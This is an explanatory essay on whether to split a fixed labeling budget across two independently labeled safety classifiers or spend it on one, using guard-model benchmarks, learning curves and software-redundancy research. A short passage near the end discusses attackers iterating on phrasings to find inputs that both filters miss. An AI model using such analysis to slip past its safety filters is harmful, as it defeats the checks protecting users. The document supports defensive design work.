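# One stronger safety classifier or two separately labeled ones: how to spend a fixed labeling budget

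## What does a labeling budget buy, and what are the options?

A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots place such classifiers around the main language model. An input filter checks the user's request before the chatbot answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Classifiers built for this job are also called guard models. They learn what counts as harmful from texts that someone has labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and careful labels cost money.

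A developer with a budget for a fixed number of labels can use them all to train one classifier. Alternatively, the developer can split them between two classifiers, have each share labeled separately, and block any text that at least one classifier flags. The single classifier will usually be more accurate than either of the two, but each of the two can catch harmful texts that the other misses. Which option lets less harm through depends mostly on how often both classifiers in the pair miss the same harmful text.

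### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

During training, the classifier scores each example, usually between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier so that examples labeled harmful score higher and examples labeled harmless score lower. The developer holds back some labeled examples for testing, because a classifier's performance on examples it trained on doesn't reliably predict its performance on new ones.

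To turn a score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. The rule can be slightly more complex. For example, the base guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores an answer at successive points and flags it if any score reaches 0.91 or three scores in a row reach 0.86.

A miss is a harmful text that the classifier lets through, and the miss rate, p, is the share of harmful texts that it misses. A false alarm is a harmless text that the classifier blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms. The effect can be large. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 moderation systems, reports that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B misses 5.1% of harmful requests in its strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as harmful, and 17.7% in its loose mode.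 Because the same model can have such different miss rates, a miss rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

Current guard models vary widely. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four of them on about 200 items from each of six public safety datasets, half harmful and half harmless. Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests and left out borderline content, so their items are more clear-cut.

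| Guard model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | Hu |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | Hu |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | Hu |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | Hu |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.7% | 0.0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 29.6% | 2.0% | Waibl and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 11.0% | 0.0% | Waibl and colleagues |
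| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 5.1% | 0.0% | Waibl and colleagues |

Some of these misses occur because the test counts content as harmful that the guard's policy doesn't cover. Hu points out that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, misses most of the harms in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories. Several guards miss more outside their documented coverage, but Hu does not estimate how much of ShieldGemma's 50.2% or Llama Guard 3's 34.5% has this cause. (The figures for WildGuard and Aegis may make them look better than they are, since each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test datasets.) If a guard misses a kind of harm because its policy omits it, ten thousand more labels under the same policy will not help.

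Testing uses labels too. Even with 1,100 harmful requests, the 95% interval around Qwen3Guard's 5.1% runs from 3.9% to 6.6%, so a developer with a test set of that size could easily miss a difference of one percentage point.

### What more labels buy

The learning curve p(n) = c + a·n^(−b) is a common description of how the miss rate falls as the number of training labels, n, grows. The constant c is the error floor, the part of the miss rate that more labels from the same source cannot remove. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the reducible part. Its size is set by a, and the learning exponent, b, sets how fast it shrinks. Multiplying the labels by k multiplies the reducible part by k^(−b). With b = 0.3, doubling the labels leaves 81% of the reducible misses, halving the labels increases them by 23%, and cutting the reducible misses in half takes about ten times as many labels.

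The evidence for this general shape is fairly good, though most of it comes from outside safety. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports power-law curves in every domain tested, and better architectures lowered the curves without making them steeper. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fits the version with a floor to image and language data. Theory doesn't determine b. Simple models give 1/2 or 1, but the toy model in *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) can produce any positive exponent. A developer therefore has to measure b by training on several amounts of data.

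The closest evidence on safety classifiers comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. Wu and Wei trained probes on 32 to one million labels and measured the error as the chance that a random harmful example scores below a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. As they added labels, the error fell towards a floor, which was lower for larger models. On one task, telling true statements from false ones, the probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its floor on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model.

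Their fitted curves predict that halving a set of 20,000 labels would raise the error from about 0.27 to 0.32 on the small model, and from about 0.064 to 0.069 on the large one. The second increase is smaller than the typical gap between curve and measurements, so it is indistinguishable from zero. These errors are not miss rates at a fixed threshold, and the fitted curve isn't a pure power law, so one can't calculate b from them. Still, they suggest that the effect of splitting a budget depends heavily on the underlying model.

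Some guards may already have enough training data that more labels add little. *PSRT* (2025), which presents a way to speed up guard models that reason before they answer, compares training sets of 2,500 to 40,000 examples and finds no significant improvement from the larger ones. When extra labels have stopped helping, as they had here, a developer can cut 40,000 labels to 20,000 with almost no loss in performance.

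### How often two classifiers miss the same thing

Under the either-flags rule, two classifiers read the same text and the system blocks it if at least one flags it. A harmful text gets through only if both classifiers miss it. The joint miss rate, J, is the share of harmful texts that both miss.

If the misses were independent, J would be p². They usually aren't, for instance because some harmful texts are hard for any classifier. The miss correlation, ρ, measures the departure from independence. Score each harmful text 1 if the first classifier misses it and 0 if not, do the same for the second classifier, and take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. When both classifiers have miss rate p, each column has variance p(1−p), and the covariance between them is J − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ, and rearranging gives

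J = p² + ρp(1−p).

This is exact and requires no assumption about why the misses coincide. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the version for unequal miss rates, J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If p = 6.2% and ρ = 0, the joint miss rate J is 0.062², or about 0.4%. With ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.062 × 0.938, or 2.9 percentage points, so J is about 3.3%. Out of 1,000 harmful texts, each classifier alone misses 62. The pair misses 4 if their errors are independent and 33 if ρ = 0.5. In the correlated case, the second classifier catches slightly less than half of the texts the first one missed.

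Even a small correlation can make the independent figure much too low. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use the approximation J ≈ p² + ρp for small p and note that a pair performs roughly as if independent only when ρ is about as small as p. In the example here, a correlation of 0.07 is enough to double J. Still, as Alotaibi and Ahmed stress, correlation shrinks the gain from a second safeguard without removing it, and J stays below p for any ρ under 1. That comparison holds the first classifier's accuracy fixed, however, whereas splitting a labeling budget makes the first classifier worse.

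### What "independently labeled" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and they protect against different shared mistakes.

**Different items.** Each classifier trains on its own texts, which removes shared mistakes caused by the accidents of one sample. If a slang word for a drug appears in only one training set, only the classifier trained on the other set will fail to learn it. Using different items also keeps random label noise, meaning labeling mistakes that are independent across items, from misleading both classifiers about the same example. It doesn't fix gaps in the pool both sets came from. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on disjoint halves of one dataset, labeled by the same source, and the pairs' errors on handwritten letters still had a correlation of 0.58.

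A common source can leave subtler traces than a gap. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful test requests with a model from the Mistral family, and a small Mistral model then detected about 97% of the harmful requests, well ahead of every other system. After they paraphrased the generated requests, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. These requests were in a test set, but two training sets written by the same generator could presumably share such traces too, however carefully the developer kept the items apart.

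**Different annotators.** Separate teams label the two training sets, perhaps under the same written rules. This can remove mistakes that belong to one team, such as marking threats as safe when they are in a dialect that nobody on the team reads well. If a team mislabels every item of a certain kind in the same way, it makes a systematic label error, which a classifier will learn as if it were correct. The error remains if the same team labels different items for the second set, or if the second team has the same blind spot.

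With **different written guidelines**, the definitions of "harmful" also differ, which can remove mistakes caused by the rules themselves. If one set of guidelines omits a type of fraud, every conscientious annotator will mark it harmless, and neither classifier will learn to catch it without a different set of guidelines. Existing datasets show how far definitions can differ. In Hu's comparison, BeaverTails counts a request and its answer as harmful if any of its 14 categories applies, whereas ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, requires a human toxicity rating of at least 4 out of 5.

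It is often hard to tell from the labels alone whether a disagreement comes from the annotators or the guidelines. Hu had two AI models relabel 25 items from each of six datasets under a common policy. On the Aegis dataset, the two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less with the original labels (0.68 and 0.61). Twenty-five items are too few to tell whether the Aegis labels contain systematic errors, whether they follow a different notion of harm, or whether the two models share a mistake.

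Unlike different items or different teams, different guidelines also complicate testing. Whether a classifier has missed something depends on how harm is defined, so the developer has to choose one definition for testing both classifiers. The classifier trained under the other guidelines will probably look worse on that test, and some of the harmful content that only it catches may be counted as false alarms.

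### The three options and a running example

The numbers that follow are invented. A developer has 20,000 labels for training, with test labels paid for separately. If all 20,000 train one classifier, it misses 5% of harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The learning exponent is 0.3 and, for simplicity, the error floor is zero, so a classifier trained on 10,000 labels misses 5% × 2^0.3, or about 6.2%, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%. (With a floor of 2 percentage points the figure would be 5.7%, because only the other 3 points would grow.)

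| Option | Training labels | Miss rate of each classifier | Harmful inputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 20,000 for one classifier | 5% | 5% |
| Split pair | 10,000 for each of two classifiers, separately labeled | 6.2% | 0.4% if ρ = 0; 3.3% if ρ = 0.5; 6.2% if ρ = 1 |
| Shared-label pair | the same 20,000 for two different classifiers | 5% | 0.25% if ρ = 0; 2.6% if ρ = 0.5; 5% if ρ = 1 |

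The two classifiers in the shared-label pair have to differ in something other than their labels, such as the underlying model or the training method. If ρ is the same for both pairs, the shared-label pair looks better than the split pair in every column. However, there is reason to expect a higher ρ when both classifiers learn from the same labels.

With the example's exponent of 0.3, halving the labels raises the miss rate by 23%, which is a fairly large increase. On Wu and Wei's curves, halving the labels raises error by about 19% for the small model and 8% for the large one, as far as the two measures of error are comparable. The example also ignores the extra compute needed to run two classifiers on every input, and it does not yet hold false-alarm rates equal. Under the either-flags rule, two classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together block up to 2% of harmless inputs,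 twice what the single classifier blocks.

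## How have engineers chosen between one better component and a redundant pair?

Since at least the 1960s, reliability engineers have studied how to divide a fixed budget between better parts and more parts. Software engineers later asked whether a company should write one program very carefully or pay separate teams to write several ordinary ones, and engineers have disagreed about the answer for decades. The software question is the closer precedent for labeling because a manager can divide programming effort about as freely as a developer can divide a labeling budget.

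### Better parts or more parts

Take a machine with several stages that stops working if any stage fails. Stage i holds nᵢ copies of a part side by side and works as long as one copy does. Each copy costs cᵢ and works with probability rᵢ. If the parts fail independently, stage i fails with probability (1 − rᵢ)^nᵢ, and the machine works with probability

R = [1 − (1 − r₁)^n₁] × [1 − (1 − r₂)^n₂] × …

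The redundancy-allocation problem is to choose n₁, n₂, … to maximize R while keeping the total cost, c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …, within the budget. Fyffe, Hines and Lee (1968), in *System Reliability Allocation and a Computational Algorithm*, treated this sort of allocation as a sequence of decisions, one per stage, and solved it by dynamic programming, which builds the best overall plan from the best plans for fewer stages. With many stages and kinds of part, the number of combinations grows so fast that no known method solves every case efficiently.

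A pair of classifiers is a single stage with two parts, so there are few combinations to consider. But the labeling problem is harder in another way, because each classifier's quality depends on its share of the budget. In *Determining Component Reliability and Redundancy for Optimum System Reliability*, Tillman, Hwang and Kuo (1977) extended the hardware problem in this direction. They let the designer choose each part's reliability as well as the number of copies, and determined the best trade-off between adding parts and improving them. In their review of the field, *The Evolution of System Reliability Optimization*, Coit and Zio (2018) call this the reliability-redundancy allocation problem and describe it as the most general formulation.

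The choice depends on how quickly spending makes a part more reliable. *Least-Cost Allocations of Reliability Investment*, an early paper in operations research, solves the case in which a stage's failure probability falls exponentially with spending. In that case, doubling the money squares the failure probability, so a part that fails 10% of the time becomes one that fails 1% of the time. Two independent parts that each fail 10% of the time cost the same in total and also fail together 1% of the time. The two options are therefore equally reliable for the same money, and if the pair has even a slight tendency to fail together, the single part is better.

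Learning curves for classifiers are usually much flatter than that. If doubling the money spent on a part only cuts its failure rate from 10% to 5%, two independent 10% parts will both fail 1% of the time, a fifth as often as the improved part. The pair remains more reliable unless shared failures raise its failure rate to 5%.

### When one cause disables both parts

Coit and Zio note that the older optimization methods commonly assumed that parts fail independently. Real parts share power supplies, buildings and maintenance crews. If two pumps stand in the same basement, a flood stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to account for it is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a part's failures whose cause also disables its partner.

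If each part fails with probability q, a common cause takes out both with probability βq. The remaining failures, with probability (1 − β)q for each part, coincide only by chance. The pair therefore fails with a probability of about

βq + [(1 − β)q]².

Suppose the budget buys either one part that fails 1% of the time or two cheaper parts that each fail 3% of the time.

| Beta factor | Failure probability of the pair | Failure probability of the single good part |
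|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 1% |
| 0.32 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 1% |

If failures are independent, the pair fails about eleven times less often than the good part. If one failure in ten has a common cause (β = 0.1), the pair fails only 2.7 times less often, and common causes account for 80% of its failures. The pair and the good part are equally reliable when β is about 0.32. This is close to 1/3, the good part's failure probability divided by the cheap part's, because few of the pair's failures then come from both parts failing independently.

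When failures are rare, β nearly equals the correlation ρ between the two parts' failures. At the tie in this example, ρ is 0.31. The formula also shows that improving both parts enough to halve q cuts chance coincidences to a quarter but common-cause failures only to half, so common causes account for nearly all the remaining failures in a pair of excellent parts.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

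According to City, University of London's page on its own research, the literature on common-mode faults and beta factors in hardware is huge. Interest in redundant software grew from the 1980s onwards, partly because engineers found it very hard to make a single program extremely reliable by testing and debugging.

Extra copies of a hardware component protect against wear, but not against a mistake in its design. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that identical copies of a program all fail together whenever an input triggers a design fault. Redundancy in software therefore requires different programs. In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task, typically without communicating, and the system runs all the programs on every input.

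The rule for combining the outputs makes a large difference. In a two-out-of-three system, three programs vote, and the system fails if at least two of them fail. In a one-out-of-two pair, one working program is enough. Some protection systems for industrial plants work this way, with either program able to order a shutdown. A pair of classifiers under the either-flags rule has the same structure.

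Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that diverse programs running in parallel are significantly better than even a state-of-the-art single program, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. But he judged that replacing one ordinary program with three that vote improves reliability more than putting all the effort into one excellent program. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as reliability targets rise. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, summarize his reasoning and then dispute it.

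### Two experiments with opposite trends

Littlewood and colleagues tested this expectation on data from two experiments. In one, students at two universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar echoes whether a missile was approaching, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. The average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs and the worst on 0.9%, while six never failed. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that they concluded only that the programs did not fail independently. The experiment doesn't show that redundant software is useless, though many people have since cited it as proof of that.

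The other dataset comes from an experiment by David Eckhardt of NASA and colleagues, who tested 20 programs on about 900,000 inputs each. They also simulated sensor failures, which gave six sets of operating conditions.

Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst Knight-Leveson programs one at a time to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the failure rates. They removed the best programs to imitate a worse process. They also compared the six operating conditions in the Eckhardt data. The table shows some of their results, with failure rates converted to failures per million inputs.

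| Programs and conditions | Average single program | Average two-out-of-three system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight-Leveson, 18 best removed | 1,955 | 243 | 8 |
| Knight-Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| Knight-Leveson, 4 worst removed | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| Knight-Leveson, 15 worst removed | 17 | 0.2 | 92 |
| Eckhardt, conditions with the most failures | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |
| Eckhardt, second most | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
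| Eckhardt, third most | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| Eckhardt, fewest | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |

In the Knight-Leveson data, the ratio mostly rises as the programs get better, as Hatton expected, but removing the four worst programs lowers it from 19 to 7. The figure of 92 is uncertain because it is based on only a handful of coincident failures. By that point only 12 programs remain, and the average system made from three of them failed 0.2 times in a million inputs.

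The Eckhardt data show the opposite trend. Voting helps least, by a factor of 2.1, where single programs fail least, and the two highest ratios occur where they fail most.

Neither experiment was designed to measure how dependence changes with reliability, and Littlewood and colleagues accept that critics could call the data unsuitable. The comparisons also differ, since one removes programs and the other changes the environment in which the same programs run. Their opposite trends undermine Hatton's general claim, though they don't show that he was wrong about any particular project. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a developer can't be sure diversity will be worthwhile without measuring how strongly the programs' failures depend on each other. Ideally, the developer would also predict how this dependence will change as the programs improve, which is even harder.

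Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, found a similar problem when they combined Knight-Leveson programs into one-out-of-two pairs, with one program from each university. The average pair failed on about 11 inputs per million, which is 64 times better than the average single program but 30 times worse than if the programs had failed independently.

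Suppose a better development process makes every program 100 times more reliable. The pair will fail once in ten million inputs if the factor of 64 stays the same, or once in a billion if the factor of 30 does. Popov and colleagues know of no theory that justifies applying either factor to a new project.

Putting the averages into the formula for J with unequal miss rates gives a correlation ρ of only about 0.02. This small correlation made joint failures 30 times as common as independence predicts because the average program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand.

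### Sha's case for one program

The ratios in the table compare a system of three programs with one program that took about a third of the effort. Deciding how to spend a fixed budget also requires knowing how much a single program would improve with three times the effort, which neither experiment measured.

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, studied how reliability depends on a program's complexity and on the resources available for developing it. Lecture slides based on his own, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the model as

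R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort that goes into it and k is a constant. The failure rate is kC/E, so a program that gets a third of the effort fails three times as often. The slides conclude that redundancy "does not win" once the teams have to share a fixed budget. According to leepike, in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, a blog post on the subject, Sha's answer was "almost always" to build one program, even if the faults of different programs are uncorrelated.

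The slides use the example of a program that, when developed with the full budget, runs for an average of ten years before it fails. If faults are independent and effort is divided equally, the formula gives the following probabilities of failure within one year.

| Design | Each program fails | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One program with the whole budget | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Three voting programs with a third each | 25.9% | 16.7% |
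| One-out-of-two pair with half each | 18.1% | 3.3% |

In this example, one program is more reliable than three voting programs, but a one-out-of-two pair, which needs only one working program, fails about a third as often as the single program. The single program's advantage over voting also depends on the example's high failure probability. If the program with the whole budget fails only 1% of the time, the three voting programs fail 0.26% of the time and the pair fails 0.04% of the time.

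If a single program with the whole budget has failure probability f, each program in a pair has failure probability 1 − (1 − f)², or f(2 − f). The pair is more reliable if f²(2 − f)² is less than f, which holds for any f below about 38%. The same calculation for three voting programs gives a limit of about 4.4%. Safety-critical software usually has to fail much less often than either limit. The primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, for example, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If faults are independent, Sha's formula therefore supports redundancy over most of the range that matters for safety, and the claim that one program is "almost always" better is much too strong.

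Faults aren't independent, so his assumption about effort should be combined with the measured ratios. If three times the effort cuts a program's failures to a third, voting is the better use of that effort when it reduces failures by more than a factor of three. Every ratio that Littlewood and colleagues calculated from the Knight-Leveson data exceeds three, as do five of the six from the Eckhardt data, although one of those five is only 3.4. By this calculation, dividing the effort is usually better. The exception, a ratio of 2.1, occurs where the individual programs were already the most reliable.

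The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that failures fall in proportion to effort. Littlewood and colleagues review strong evidence that debugging has diminishing returns, because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first and the rare ones last. In one large set of problem reports from IBM systems, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. This suggests that the last part of a large budget often improves reliability only slightly, which favors a second program, but it doesn't establish the exact proportion the calculation assumes.

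Extra testing may also miss the faults that matter most to a redundant system. Knight and Leveson describe a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause correlated failures. They suggest that test designers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

High failure rates limit how much voting helps, even when dependence is modest. Knight and Leveson list another experiment, by John Kelly, in which the average program failed on 27% of 100 test inputs and systems of three failed on 20%. Independent programs voting in threes would still have failed on 18%, so the small improvement is mostly due to the high failure rate and the majority rule. An independent one-out-of-two pair of such programs would have failed on 7%. Knight and Leveson note that the inputs may have been unusually difficult. Many guard models miss 10% or more of harmful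 requests in public tests, so the choice between voting and an either-flags rule matters for them too.

Sha recommended backing up the complex program with a much simpler one that handles only the safety-critical part of the job. In the slides, a car with power steering keeps a mechanical link, so the driver can still steer, though less comfortably, if the power fails. If half the budget in the ten-year example goes to a backup with a tenth of the complexity, the backup has a 2% chance of failing within the year. The chance that both programs fail is 0.36%, again assuming independence, which is a ninth of the probability for two equally complex programs. For a classifier, a rough counterpart would be a second filter that covers only the gravest harms, although it wouldn't catch anything else the main classifier misses.

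### What the dispute left open

Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the experiments and the models and call it "uncertain" whether a limited budget does more good when spent on one version or on several. They consider the doubt strongest when a project can freely shift effort between versions, and weaker when developers have already done everything useful to improve each version or are combining existing products.

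This distinction applies fairly directly to classifiers. Adding a second off-the-shelf guard model leaves the first as accurate as before, whereas splitting 20,000 new labels between two models makes the first less accurate than if it had received them all. The software evidence is least decisive about whether to split.

Their review also describes two aircraft makers that chose differently. Both used diverse processors. Airbus also used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and this communication is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Labeling teams face the same difficulty. Annotators who discuss confusing cases with each other and with the guideline writers may produce better labels, but they may also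 come to share mistakes.

Costs don't rise in proportion to the number of versions either. Each team has to write its own code, but the company needs to specify the requirements only once, and it can save on testing by comparing the programs' outputs and investigating disagreements. Two classifiers offer a similar benefit. When they disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so a developer can send those inputs to annotators first.

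A second version of a program also insures against the first turning out unusually bad. Software development produces very uneven results, and failure rates in the Knight-Leveson experiment ranged from zero to 0.9%. Averages don't reflect this benefit. For classifiers, the equivalent danger is a faulty batch of labels, which would affect the whole of a single classifier but only one of a split pair.

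### Dividing the testing effort

Vaidya, Singh and Krishna (1993), in *Trade-offs in developing fault tolerant software*, worked out how to divide a limited testing time among redundant programs to maximize the reliability of the whole system. In the design they analyzed, one program runs, an acceptance test checks its result, and another program takes over if the result fails.

The acceptance test in this design is much like a safety classifier. It can let an error through or reject a correct result, and Vaidya and colleagues note that it may be impossible to reduce both kinds of mistake at once. Their reliability analysis therefore includes the test's coverage and its false alarms, which the experiments with redundant programs did not.

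Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, asked whether testers should keep using one technique for finding faults or divide their effort between two. Let a(i) be the probability that one round of technique A misses fault i, and b(i) the same probability for technique B. They assume that, for each fault, separate rounds succeed or fail independently. Two rounds of A then miss fault i with probability a(i)², two rounds of B with probability b(i)², and one round of each with probability a(i)b(i).

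To get the effect on reliability, one averages these products over all faults, with more weight on those that cause more failures. If the average of a(i)² equals the average of b(i)², the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality guarantees that the average of a(i)b(i) is smaller, unless each fault is as hard to find with A as with B. So if two rounds of A would be as effective as two rounds of B, a team should do one round of each. Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to more than two techniques and show that, under similar conditions, it is best to spread the effort as evenly as possible.

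They illustrated this with data from an experiment in which students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults. The data cover 27 students who checked the code by reading it and 36 who tested how it behaved. On average, a checker missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester 48.3%. From these results, Littlewood and colleagues estimated how many faults different combinations would miss:

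| Combination | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% |
| Two rounds of checking | 24.4% |
| One round of each | 18.9% |

Two rounds of checking would miss only about 18% of faults if every fault were equally hard to find. The actual estimate is higher because a fault that one checker misses is probably hard for the next to find too. Testers have different weaknesses. In one case, 15% of the checkers but 94% of the testers missed a planted fault, and in another, 78% of the checkers but 19% of the testers did. Mixing the techniques therefore beat repeating checking, even though checking alone was clearly better than testing alone. If one technique is far superior, though, repeating it can still be the best use of the time.

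The result has limited bearing on the choice between a single classifier and a split pair. Two rounds of checking are two separate searches, and anything either one finds counts. A single classifier trained on 20,000 labels produces only one score for each input, so it is not equivalent to two classifiers trained on 10,000 labels each. The railway data are better evidence on how to design the pair. If a developer is going to use two classifiers anyway, the data suggest making them differ in which inputs are difficult for them, even if one of them loses some accuracy.

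### From programs to classifiers

A split pair of classifiers resembles a one-out-of-two pair of programs. Both pairs work as long as one member does, and both divide a common budget. Shared labeling guidelines correspond to a shared specification, and building the two members separately doesn't guarantee independent errors in either case.

Effort spent on software removes failures more directly than labels do. A programmer who finds a fault can usually repair it, and a successful repair permanently removes a definite set of failures. A classifier developer can collect more examples of a kind of harm that the classifier misses, but the new examples shift its scores in general and may make it worse on something else. Splitting the budget also raises the error rate much less for classifiers than for software. Under Sha's formula, halving the effort on a reliable program nearly doubles its failures,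 whereas halving the labels raises a classifier's misses by only 23% if the learning exponent is 0.3.

The levels of reliability differ even more. The average Knight-Leveson program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while each half-budget classifier in the example with 20,000 labels misses 6.2% of harmful inputs. A correlation of 0.02 made joint failures of the programs 30 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. For the two classifiers, the same correlation would raise the joint miss rate only from about 0.4% to 0.5%. But there's no reason to expect classifiers to have correlations as low as the programs did. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.58 between image classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset.

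The hardware and software comparisons of failure rates also don't account for the extra false alarms from a redundant pair. A one-out-of-two pair raises every false alarm that either member would raise, but the software experiments counted every wrong output as a failure without separating false alarms from misses. In a power plant, a false alarm causes an unnecessary shutdown, so engineers sometimes prefer two-out-of-three voting, in which a single faulty channel can't stop the plant by itself. A classifier developer can instead raise both thresholds, which reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

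Finally, nobody chooses the radar echoes or pump failures to defeat the system. Coffman and Gearhart (2024), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, write that fault tolerance aims to detect and recover from random errors, and that many critical systems don't properly account for an adversary's deliberate actions. They still argue for software diversity as a defense against cyberattacks. Diversity could plausibly help classifiers too, since a phrasing that fools one may not fool the other.

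It is harder to say how much a second classifier slows an attacker down. If attackers tried harmful inputs at random, they would need 20 attempts on average to get past a single classifier with a 5% miss rate, and about 260 to get past two half-budget classifiers with independent misses. A real attacker can do better by keeping whatever wording has worked so far and changing the rest, or by looking for tricks that work on most language models. An attacker searching this way could find inputs on which the two classifiers' misses are much more correlated than on ordinary harmful requests. A developer who expects such attacks would need to measure ρ on those inputs separately.

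## How correlated can misses be before splitting the labels stops paying?

In the example with 20,000 labels, the split pair beats the single classifier if its miss correlation is 0.5 and loses if it is 1, so the two options tie somewhere in between. If we ignore false alarms, the correlation at which they tie, ρ*, depends only on the miss rate of a classifier trained on all the labels and the miss rate of one trained on half.

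### The break-even correlation

Call these miss rates p₁ and p₂. Both members of the split pair miss the same text with probability p₂² + ρp₂(1 − p₂), so the pair lets less harm through than the single classifier if

p₂² + ρp₂(1 − p₂) < p₁.

Subtracting p₂² from both sides and dividing by p₂(1 − p₂) gives the condition ρ < ρ*, where

ρ* = (p₁/p₂ − p₂) / (1 − p₂).

In the example, p₁/p₂ is 5%/6.16%, or 0.812, and ρ* is (0.812 − 0.062)/0.938, or 0.80.

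With an error floor of zero, halving the labels multiplies the miss rate by 2^b, so p₁/p₂ equals 2^(−b). If p₂ is small, subtracting it from this ratio and dividing by 1 − p₂ changes little, so ρ* is close to 2^(−b). For b = 0.3, this approximation gives ρ* ≈ 0.81.

The second half-budget classifier misses a share p₂ + ρ(1 − p₂) of the harmful texts that the first one misses. Multiplying this share by p₂ gives the joint miss rate, so the same condition holds exactly when the share is below p₁/p₂, or 2^(−b). With b = 0.3, the second classifier has to catch more than 19% of the first one's misses for the pair to beat the single classifier. A developer who has trained both half-budget classifiers can measure this directly on a test set.

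| Learning exponent b | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second must catch | ρ* if p₁ = 5% | ρ* if p₁ = 34.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.44 | none: the pair always loses |

A flat learning curve favors the pair because halving the labels then raises the miss rate only slightly. At b = 0.1, it rises from 5% to 5.4%, and the second classifier needs to catch only one in fifteen of the first one's misses for the pair to match a single classifier trained on all the labels. At b = 1, each half-budget classifier misses 10%, so the second has to catch half of the first one's misses.

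### Why poor classifiers make poor backups

The last column of the table uses the 34.5% miss rate that Hu measured for Llama Guard 3 8B. At that rate, with b at 0.3, each half-budget classifier misses 42.5% of harmful texts. The second classifier still needs to catch only 19% of the first one's misses, so it can miss up to 81% of them. But it would miss 42.5% of them even if the errors were independent, compared with 6.2% in the running example, so less correlation is enough to push it past the 81% limit.

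The possible gain is smaller too. With independent misses, the weak pair lets through 18% of harmful texts, about half as many as the weak single classifier. In the running example, the pair lets through a thirteenth as many as the single classifier.

If the classifiers are poor enough, the pair loses even with independent misses. This happens when p₂² is larger than p₁. Since p₂ = 2^b × p₁, the condition becomes

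p₁ > 2^(−2b),

which is 66% at b = 0.3, 50% at b = 0.5 and 25% at b = 1. Suppose a classifier trained on all the labels misses 70% of a new type of fraud. At b = 0.3, each half-budget classifier misses 86% of it, and two independent ones both miss 74%. In the bottom right cell of the table, no correlation can save the pair. Each half-budget classifier there misses 69% of harmful texts, so their misses must overlap on at least 38%, which is already more than 34.5%.

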